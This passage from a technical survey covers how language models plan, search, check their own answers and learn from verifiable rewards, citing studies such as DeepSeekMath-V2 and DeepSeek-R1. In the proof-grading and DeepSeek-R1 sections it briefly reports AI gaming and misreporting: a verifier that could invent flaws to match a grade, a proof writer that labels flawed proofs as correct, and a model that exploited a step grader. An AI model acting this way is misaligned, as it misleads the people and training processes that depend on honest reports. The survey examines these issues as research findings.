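Teacherless training either works almost perfectly or fails completely. The small transformer learned only the easiest graph this way, and Mamba learned none. Reversal is much more reliable, but someone has to know that the problem is easier backwards. Addition is easier backwards because carries start at the last digit, but nobody knows a similarly convenient order for writing a novel. In a test with three-digit sums, both methods needed fewer examples than ordinary training.

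A third remedy changes only the training text. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, copied a later part of the answer to an earlier position and put it between two special markers. In the example above, node 7 would be followed by 58 between the markers, then by 31, 58 and 4. The model still predicts one token at a time, but it has to work out 58 before it has seen 31. About half of the training examples kept their original form.

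The researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on these texts. After ordinary training, it did no better than chance. After training with the inserted nodes, it solved all the test puzzles with five-node paths, even with 20 arms, without first writing an intermediate goal. On ten-node paths with two arms, it was right half the time, no better than chance, when it wrote the path directly, but 91% of the time when it first wrote its own intermediate goal.

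The method also helped on a more varied task, finding groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Accuracy on the largest graphs rose from 27% to 51%. Results for children's stories were mixed. GPT-4, used as the judge, chose the method's stories 77% of the time when the model received a goal sentence and the comparison model received example stories. Without a goal sentence, the figure was 40%. These results suggest that the inserted text makes stories easier to steer, but not that it helps a model plan better stories on its own.

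Other methods train a model to predict several upcoming tokens at each position. Thankaraj and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as a large-scale example of this multi-token prediction. A model trained this way still has to predict far enough ahead to reach the token that matters, which in a story may be thousands of tokens away.

### Is next-token prediction really at fault?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects story writing, because a model can easily predict how a plot resolves after reading everything that leads up to it. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that they did not test larger models. Thankaraj and colleagues later tested larger models. After ordinary training, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 perfectly solved the puzzles with two or five arms and five-node paths, but it still performed at chance with 20 arms or with ten-node paths.

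Frydenlund disputes the explanation more directly in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). He confirmed that small transformers fail even on graphs with nine nodes, then found several minor changes that allowed them to learn. In one, the training goal could be any node on the arm instead of always the last. Some examples then required tracing back only one or two links, and the model could learn these before longer ones. Training on arms of different lengths also helped. Both changes left the lookup shortcut available, so blocking it cannot be essential.

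Frydenlund concludes that the original training gives the model too much information. Because the model always receives the true earlier nodes, most of the answer only trains the lookup, and the model never practises smaller parts of the real solution. Hiding some of those nodes provided this practice on small graphs, even when all the graphs were the same size. He also questions whether the task tests planning at all. In another experiment, the models had to list each arm's first node together with its last, which requires no choice between arms, yet only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. In some versions, the models correctly wrote the first node of an arm but could not find its end, so the hard part was apparently following a chain of links inside the network.

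The order of the links matters too. Information in a transformer passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a network needs different methods depending on which of two links comes first. When Frydenlund mixed the arms together but kept each arm's links in order, ordinary training worked on small graphs. An earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), noted that teacherless training did not work consistently.

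These results refute the claim that next-token prediction can never teach this task. But each of Frydenlund's methods worked less well as he added arms or lengthened them, and he tested at most five arms and 15 nodes per path. He reports that Saparov and colleagues had similar trouble on larger graphs of other shapes, even when the model wrote out a search. The path-star task therefore shows that a training set can keep a model from learning a simple method. It is weaker evidence about ordinary text, which contains both easy and hard versions of many problems.

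### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model trained largely on ordinary text. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it, and it wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The model's internal state contained a representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of that second line.

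To test whether this representation affected the line, the researchers suppressed it, and the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "green" but no longer rhymed. The model had therefore chosen a likely ending in advance and used it to write the words before it.

Next-token training can reward this behaviour. Expecting "rabbit" makes the words that lead up to it easier to predict, so the plan lowers the loss on several tokens. Attention heads also let the network use its internal state from the end of the first line when it predicts later tokens, so training on those tokens can change what the network computes at that earlier point. In the original path-star task, by contrast, a model can predict the later nodes perfectly without a plan.

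Planning a rhyme is also easier than tracing a chain of links. The first line suggests a sound and a subject, and the model only has to find a word that fits both and plan a single line around it. The experiment shows that the model chose among familiar words, but not that it tested several complete lines and abandoned those that failed. Since Claude 3.5 Haiku also went through post-training, the experiment cannot show that training on next-word prediction alone produced the ability.

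### Learning from other people's dead ends

If finished solutions leave out the search, developers can add it to the training text. Gandhi and colleagues did this for Countdown. They wrote 12 simple search programs. Some followed one path as far as possible before trying another, while others compared several paths at each stage. The programs used rough measures of progress, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target. The researchers then recorded each search as text, including the dead ends.

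For the puzzle with 74, 24, 36 and 44, one record starts by listing five openings. It then lists several ways to continue from one of them, 74 − 44 = 30, and does the same for the others. Eventually it returns to 74 − 44 = 30 and 36 − 24 = 12, and then gives 30 − 12 = 18. Each step lists the remaining numbers and the operations so far, so the model can read its position in the search from the text.

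Gandhi and colleagues trained two 250-million-parameter networks from scratch, each on 500,000 puzzles. One learned from clean solutions and the other from the recorded searches, only 57% of which reached the target. On puzzles with new sets of numbers, the network trained on clean solutions solved 25.7%, while the network trained on searches solved 51.3%, even though it had seen fewer correct solutions.

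The comparison does not separate the benefit of learning to search from that of making more attempts, because the second network could test many combinations before it finished, while the first wrote only one. The result still shows that a network can keep track of a search in text, since no outside program supplied the list of remaining numbers. The network made about two arithmetic errors per search on average, and it solved slightly fewer puzzles than the average for the programs that produced its training data.

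Training the network further on its own successful searches raised its accuracy by about five percentage points, and a reinforcement learning method that also rewarded shorter searches raised it by about six. The improved networks solved roughly 36% of the training puzzles that the original searches had failed to solve. They also solved about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 programs could solve, so they did more than copy any single program.

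A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), combines the two kinds of training text. It takes a failed search by the model, inserts the next correct step where the search went wrong, and lets the model continue from there. The resulting text contains the correct steps in the kind of messy context where the model would have to find them.

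### A search that did not transfer

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a much less successful attempt. The researcher used puzzles from a public competition. Each puzzle has several equations with symbols in place of the digits and operators, and the solver has to work out which digit or operation each symbol stands for and whether the numbers are written backwards. A program that tries possibilities and backtracks answered 71% of the puzzles, and many of the others were ambiguous.

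The researcher turned the program's method into written steps and trained a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on them. The model's accuracy stayed between 1% and 7% across eleven versions of the steps, and neither reinforcement learning nor training on its own successes raised it above that range. During reinforcement learning, the model almost never solved a real puzzle, so there was hardly anything to reward.

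A line-by-line check found that the model's arithmetic was right on at least 97% of the lines in the main kinds of elimination step, but its conclusions about whether to reject a possibility were right only 16% to 57% of the time. In one case, the model correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, which was the digit it needed, then concluded that nothing matched and rejected the right operation. In the training texts, "none matches" had always followed evidence that justified it, and the model had learned to write the phrase at that point without learning to check the evidence.

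To test whether search was the obstacle, the researcher revealed which digits the symbols stood for and retrained the model. Accuracy on 42 puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. Revealing half of the digits raised it only to 5%. The model could therefore do most of the steps other than search in many of the puzzles, but it still failed on almost all of them when it had to do part of the search.

Training on written searches did help with another type of puzzle, where the model had to find a hidden rule that changes strings of eight bits. Accuracy was about 5% after training on traces written by the researcher, because these traces stated the right rule without showing how to find it. Training on the model's own successful attempts raised accuracy from 53% to 68%. This method keeps only the attempts with correct answers, so it resembles the reward training that also encourages models to backtrack.

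The winning team avoided most of the search that the symbol puzzles required. They used a program to work out in advance which digits and operations could fit each pattern of repeated symbols, then trained the model to memorise the resulting catalogue of 4,205 patterns. When solving a puzzle, the model recalled the possibilities for one equation and checked them against the others. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* concludes that the model learned to memorise and verify, but not to search.

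### Why one search was easier to learn

The Countdown and symbol experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Countdown | Symbol puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilities | 1,152 sequences of operations | About 50 billion combinations of digits and operations |
| Clues during the search | Distance from the target | The symbols give no clue to their digits |
| Size of the model | 250 million parameters | 30 billion parameters |
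| Training | Whole network, from scratch | 880 million added parameters, with the original network unchanged |
| Maximum length of text | 4,096 tokens | 7,680 tokens |
| Accuracy | 51% | 1% to 7% |

The larger model did worse, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The number of possibilities probably matters most. A model can write out a useful share of 1,152 sequences, but not of 50 billion combinations. Gandhi and colleagues report that Countdown searches with five numbers instead of four can take 60,000 tokens, so Countdown would soon reach the same limit.

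How the text records the search may also matter. The Countdown model restated its position at each step. In one version of the symbol experiment, 69% of attempts got stuck repeating what the model had already tried, because it kept no usable record of earlier attempts. Neither study varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* also tested three models with 3 to 21 billion parameters, which scored at most 4% after the same training, and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, which scored 5% without it. But all of them had to stay within 7,680 tokens, a severe limit for a long search, and the researcher did only one training run for each trained model. The results are weak evidence about newer models that can write much longer chains of thought.

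The two studies are compatible if the second one's conclusion is narrowed. Even the winning model did a short search in its written steps, trying the possibilities it remembered and backtracking when they contradicted another equation. A program that the team wrote had already done the large search.

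## Can a language model check its own answers?

A search needs a test to decide which attempts to keep. The model trained on symbol puzzles failed at this step, often doing the arithmetic correctly and then rejecting the right operation. A model that checked answers reliably could make many attempts at a hard problem and keep one that passes, even if most were wrong.

### When checking is easier than answering

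Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. One multiplication confirms that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but finding those factors means trying one divisor after another. The class NP contains all problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most theorists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, though no one has proved it.

Checking a fact takes the same information as stating it, so a model that has never learned the winning lottery numbers for a certain day can't work out whether proposed numbers are right. A reader can check a proof written in ordinary language without being able to invent it, but has to follow every step, since a single gap can make the proof invalid.

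A model can also recognise answers it would almost never write. Suppose training raises the probability of each correct solution to a puzzle from one in a billion to two in a billion, and leaves the probabilities of wrong solutions unchanged. Comparing the probabilities before and after training then identifies every correct solution, although the model still has almost no chance of producing one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a constant-factor increase in the probability of correct answers is always enough for this kind of checking.

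These arguments show what is possible, not what actual models do. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that the difference between solving and checking much affects how well a language model performs. They argue that if a model mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training text, the number of steps a problem takes should be largely irrelevant.

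### Measuring the gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model recognises correct answers and how well it produces them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measure it for factual questions with two scores:

production = average probability that the model gives the correct answer

checking = (1 − α) × share of correct candidates accepted + α × share of wrong candidates rejected

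Here α is the proportion of wrong candidates among those the model judges. If α is 0.9, a model that rejects every candidate gets a checking score of 90%. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a model could get by always giving the verdict that is more often correct. The checking score also depends on how plausible the wrong candidates are. For example, "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

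*Mind the Gap* (2024) measures how much a model's answers improve when the model filters them with its own verdicts. This improvement, called the gap, depends on how one asks for the verdict. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, multiple-choice verdicts gave a relative gap of 7.5% for a Qwen-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters and −6.1% for one with 14 billion, meaning that filtering made the larger model's answers worse. When the models reasoned in writing before giving a yes-or-no verdict, the gaps were 4.0% and 1.8%.

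### Verifiers for school mathematics

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to train a separate checker. They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They trained a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 for each training problem, and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For each test problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest.

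A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of its own size did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems, probably because it memorised their answers. Pairing a large model that writes solutions with a small verifier worked better than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the verifiers often relied on rough signs of quality instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

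Accuracy rose with the number of sampled solutions up to 400 and then fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates very highly. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a verifier raised the accuracy of a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, from 68.2% to 81.5% on GSM8K.

A label based on the final answer also rewards solutions that reach it through faulty reasoning, and doesn't show where a failed solution went wrong. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI therefore had people grade individual steps, up to the first mistake. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compares a verifier trained on 800,000 of these grades with one trained on final answers. Each chose among 1,860 solutions per problem on part of MATH, a harder set of problems. The verifier trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the other verifier for 72.4%, while the most common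 answer was correct for 69.6%. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

The two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, using the same solutions for both. The large step grader replaced the human graders, and grading steps again worked better. However, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step graders typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general models prompted to criticise each step.

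### What an accepted answer is worth

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Only half of the accepted answers are correct, although the checker judges 90% of all answers correctly.

In general, if p is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

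share of accepted answers that are correct = pt/(pt + (1 − p)f)

The formula does not include the number of answers. With 10,000 answers, 900 correct and 900 wrong ones pass, so half of the passing answers are still correct. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some answer passes, but not that a passing answer is correct. The table shows the effect of the other quantities for a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers.

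| Correct before checking | Wrong answers accepted | Correct among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |

A checker of fixed quality is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where people most want to use one. Majority voting cannot replace a checker there. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 solutions to each problem in a mathematics set and found that, for many problems, correct solutions appeared but were too rare to win a vote.

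Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this ceiling holds no matter how much computing power is used to generate new samples. In their programming experiments, which used incomplete tests as the checker, weaker models also wrote more wrong programs that passed than stronger models did. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

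Checking the same answer again can help where drawing new answers does not. Each check an answer passes multiplies its odds of being correct by t/f, which is 9 in the first example. One check turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 1, and a second turns them into 9 to 1, so 90% of the answers that pass both are correct. This holds only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of language models to prove results in economics, warns that a false lemma would go undetected if both the model writing the proof and the model checking it accepted the lemma.

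### Asking a model to reconsider

The simplest check is to ask a model to review its own answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer, and then answer again in light of the criticism. The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

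| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported that such reviews helped. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, so a review could correct a wrong answer but could not change a right one. With the answer key, GPT-4's score on GSM8K rose to 97.5% instead of falling to 89.0%.

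Another study's reported gain on a writing task arose because its review prompt had better instructions than its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before review and 75.1% after. They also tested a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5. After two rounds and nine responses in total, the copies solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent answers.

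Only 4.5% of GPT-4's first answers on GSM8K were wrong, so a review that spoiled 5% of the correct answers would lower its accuracy even if it fixed every wrong one. Accuracy after a review also depends on the wording of the prompt. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K after one review ranged from 43.5% to 58.0% across prompts, so some of the loss may come from prompts that push a model to change its answer. The sample for GPT-4 was only 200 questions per test, but the direction of the change was the same for every model.

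### Why self-criticism helped with only one puzzle

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three kinds of problem that a model can't easily solve by changing its answer a few times. The Game of 24 is a version of Countdown with four numbers and a fixed target of 24. In graph colouring, the player gives each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the player finds a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, and a disguised version keeps the rules but replaces the familiar words. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate call, and tried again if it judged the solution wrong, for up to 15 rounds.

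| Puzzle | First answer correct | Correct after self-criticism | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 79.3% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 84.5% | 18.6% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

The last two columns come from a separate test of GPT-4's verdicts. In graph colouring, GPT-4 was less likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. If 16% of the colourings were correct before checking, then by the formula only about 11% of the accepted ones would be correct, so it would be better to choose at random from all the colourings. GPT-4's criticisms often mentioned links that were not in the graph.

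In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted most of the correct plans, and about 75% of the plans it accepted would be correct. This fits the improvement from 40% to 55%, but the 75% is only a rough figure because the reported error counts for Blocksworld don't match the reported overall accuracy.

The Game of 24 shows why a good checker can still fail in a loop. GPT-4 judged 87% of the proposed expressions correctly, but only 5% of its first answers were right, so most of what it accepted would be wrong. Its labels also didn't always match its calculations. When given only expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct.

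Replacing GPT-4's verdicts with an exact checking program raised accuracy to 36% in the Game of 24 and 38% in graph colouring. GPT-4 could therefore find more solutions than it could recognise, the opposite of what was expected. These experiments, like those of Huang and colleagues, used models from 2023 that companies have long since replaced. The experiments with errors inserted into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning showed that models trained to reason at length are better at noticing mistakes.

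### Training a proof writer and a proof grader together

Even models that reason well can be bad at judging proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. They found no generation-verification gap (an advantage at checking proofs over writing them) for proofs in ordinary language, and set out to create one.

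Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and had a model write proofs. Experts graded a sample of these proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. A verifier then learned through reinforcement learning to list the problems in a proof and predict its grade. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade s′ and the expert's grade s:

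reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, the verifier could get full marks on a flawed proof by predicting the right grade and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker on expert ratings of the verifier's reports, and multiplied the reward by this checker's score. The reports' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed equally accurate. The second checker supplied these quality scores, so they don't independently confirm the improvement.

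When the proof writer wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to label the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Its training reward therefore weighted the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the accuracy of the self-assessment at 0.24. If the explanation is otherwise sound, the reward is as follows.

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
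| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

Admitting a flaw is therefore better than hiding it, and repairing it is better still. As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues generated many reports on each new proof and used further checks to test whether the alleged flaws were real. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely.

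For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each of them 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks. If a single check missed a flaw 80% of the time, 64 independent checks would all miss it less than once in a million times, but a flaw that the model cannot recognise would pass every check.

Mathematical experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. When it could not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. These expert grades are much better evidence than the paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded that comparison and the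 model had been trained to get high scores from that verifier.

### Recognising facts

Davidson and colleagues studied how the gap between recognising facts and stating them develops during training. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They then trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the sentences alone, without any questions about them. All the models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. In most of them, the gap closed with more training. When training moved on to other facts, the ability to state the old ones collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

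When a fact changed, the models had trouble recognizing that the old answer was wrong. After training on sentences that named a new cure, they gave the new cure as their answer but accepted both the new and old cures as correct. The new sentences did not state that the old cure was wrong, and real texts often leave this out too.

The researchers also tested commercial models on events from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it judged a correct score and a wrong score for the same game separately, it would accept only the correct one in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4% (0.20 × 0.12). Otherwise, it would accept both or neither. If GPT-5.4 were equally good at rejecting its own wrong scores, about 87% of the answers that passed its check would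 be correct.

The models were good at both stating and checking recent share prices, which many texts report, but never became reliable at either task for lottery numbers, which few texts repeat. More reasoning made little difference to either ability, as expected if the model never learned the fact. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 refused most requests to state such facts but refused less often when asked to check them.

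### What prediction contributes to checking

A language model's ability to check facts comes mostly from next-token prediction. The models in Davidson and colleagues' experiment learned to recognise the invented facts from plain sentences, using the ordinary next-token loss and no examples of statements judged true or false. They could use this knowledge when asked because earlier post-training had taught them to answer questions. The signals for truth that researchers have found inside models also suggest that the ability comes mostly from prediction.

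Language models have needed further training to judge long arguments. After training on prediction and rewards for final answers, DeepSeek's models still accepted bad proofs too readily, and they improved only after training on expert grades. But that training started from a model that could already read and write mathematics. Text prediction also helped the much smaller verifiers built by Cobbe and colleagues, which judged solutions better when they kept training to predict the text of solutions as well as the verdicts.

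Current models can therefore check well-documented facts and, with special training, competition proofs. How far the trained skill extends beyond mathematics is less certain. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step graders still focuses mostly on formal reasoning, where logic can establish whether a step is right. A step in a historical or medical argument may also depend on a document, so the checker has to judge whether the document supports the step.

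## What changes when a model is rewarded for correct answers?

DeepSeek trained its proof grader with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers can use the same method to train a model to answer questions. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often check an answer by comparing it with a known result or by running tests. When such checks determine the reward, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

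### A different quantity to maximise

Next-token prediction lowers the loss on texts that other people wrote. The new training raises the average reward for texts that the model writes itself:

J = average of r(x, y) over questions x and the model's own answers y

The reward r is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. In the example where 70% of texts name Sydney as Australia's capital, a model that answers "Canberra" with probability q has an average reward of q. This is highest at q = 1, so the best model gives the correct answer every time, whereas the best predictor gives it 30% of the time.

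Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the model does not lose skills that the reward doesn't measure. The penalty is a number β (beta) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old probabilities. If the model starts with probability q₀ of answering correctly, the best q then satisfies

q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) × q₀/(1 − q₀)

With q₀ = 0.3, the best probability of "Canberra" is 54% for β = 1 and 98% for β = 0.2. For β = 0.001, a value that DeepSeek has used, it is practically 100%.

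However, the answer key has to be correct. If it listed Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same training would teach the model to answer "Sydney."

### One update, step by step

*DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared in January 2025 and in *Nature* that September, describes this training in detail. The researchers trained a base model of 671 billion parameters without first showing it any worked solutions, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training on each question took four steps.

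1. The model wrote 16 answers, sampled at random, with its reasoning and its final answer between separate markers.
2. A program checked each final answer, comparing it with the known result in mathematics or running tests on it in programming. The model also earned a reward for using the markers correctly.
3. The program calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of the group.
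4. Gradient descent made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a limit on how far a single update could go.

The third step uses a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we leave out the reward for markers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution also becomes more likely.

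Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe such training as guessing and checking. They note that it still uses a next-token loss, but on the model's own guesses, weighted by reward. The model therefore practices continuing from its own mistakes, which it does not do under teacher forcing.

If all 16 answers are wrong, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has an 81% chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right. The chance falls to 15% for a model that is right 1% of the time, and to 1.6% for one that is right 0.1% of the time. This is why rewards did not help the model trained on symbol puzzles.

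### What appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training updates, and reached 86.7% with majority voting. On the hardest problems in the MATH set, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also became much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches without being rewarded for doing so. The researchers counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong" and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" hardly occurred early in training, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after 8,000. At update 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, which may account for part of the late increase.

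These habits are emergent in the sense that nobody built a component for them, but the base model may already have had the beginnings of them. Its training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that it also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether reasoning copied from other models explained the gains, the researchers applied the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It then solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the version that its developers had post-trained in the usual way. Copied reasoning is therefore not necessary for higher accuracy. The test does not rule out that the model learned to correct itself from ordinary human writing, in which people also correct themselves.

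R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, the version for the public, the researchers first trained the base model on thousands of examples in a more readable, conversational style. After this stage, the model solved only 59.0% of the AIME problems. Rewarding it for correct answers and for keeping to one language raised this to 74.0%, and later training raised it to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. But R1-Zero still scored higher on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, with 88.1% against R1's 78.8%.

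### A test of the bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that use computation are eventually the most effective, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers gain more in the short term by building their own knowledge of a subject into a program, but general methods later outperform those programs. Michael Nielsen notes in his comments on the essay that the two general methods Sutton has in mind are search and learning.

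R1-Zero fits this lesson well. The researchers supplied questions, a checker and computing power, and the model developed its own way of reasoning during training. They suspected that human examples would hold the model back, because written solutions often leave out the checking and reflection that produced them. Accuracy dropped after training on readable examples, which seems to confirm their suspicion, although *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the drop to the small number of examples.

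The researchers tried two methods that were more elaborate, and both failed. One was to grade individual steps of the model's reasoning, as OpenAI had done to choose among finished solutions. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was right, and the model learned to exploit the grader. They concluded that step graders can help rank finished answers but do not help enough to justify using them in large-scale training.

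The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which helped the program AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go. The search explores many possible continuations, guided by a second network that estimates how promising each position is. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so the researchers limited how far the search could extend each position, but it then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also could not train the second network to judge unfinished reasoning well enough.

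The failure of tree search counts against a simple reading of Sutton, because search is one of his two general methods. But R1-Zero learned to search differently, by trying and abandoning approaches within a single long answer. *DeepSeek-R1* itself stresses that one team's failure does not settle whether tree search can work. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into this kind of training. It treats 256 tokens as one move, so a solution has at most about 64 moves. The paper reports that longer moves left too few branches to explore and shorter ones took too much computation.

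The experiment also depended on human knowledge in a way that AlphaGo's successors, which learned by playing against themselves, did not. R1-Zero began with a network trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and its questions came with known answers. When the researchers tried smaller base models early in the project, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. Even a 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47.0% on the AIME through trial and error with rewards. The same model reached 72.6% when it was instead trained by distillation, learning to predict 800,000 texts generated with R1, a better reasoner. The results support Sutton's advice about how to train a capable base model further, but provide little evidence about whether trial and error could replace prediction.

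### Is the ability new?

A model that solves more problems after training may have learned something new, or it may do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

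1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A hypothetical test with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k.

| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared open models, most of them from the Qwen2.5 family, before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt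 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

The way updates work may explain this. If a model solves problem B 2% of the time and writes eight answers per update, about 85% of those groups of eight contain no correct answer, so the model learns nothing about B from them. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the same parameters. Sampling 32 answers instead of eight improved pass@k slightly, as expected if this were part of the cause, but the base model still scored higher in the end. Making the trained model's output more random did not close the gap either.

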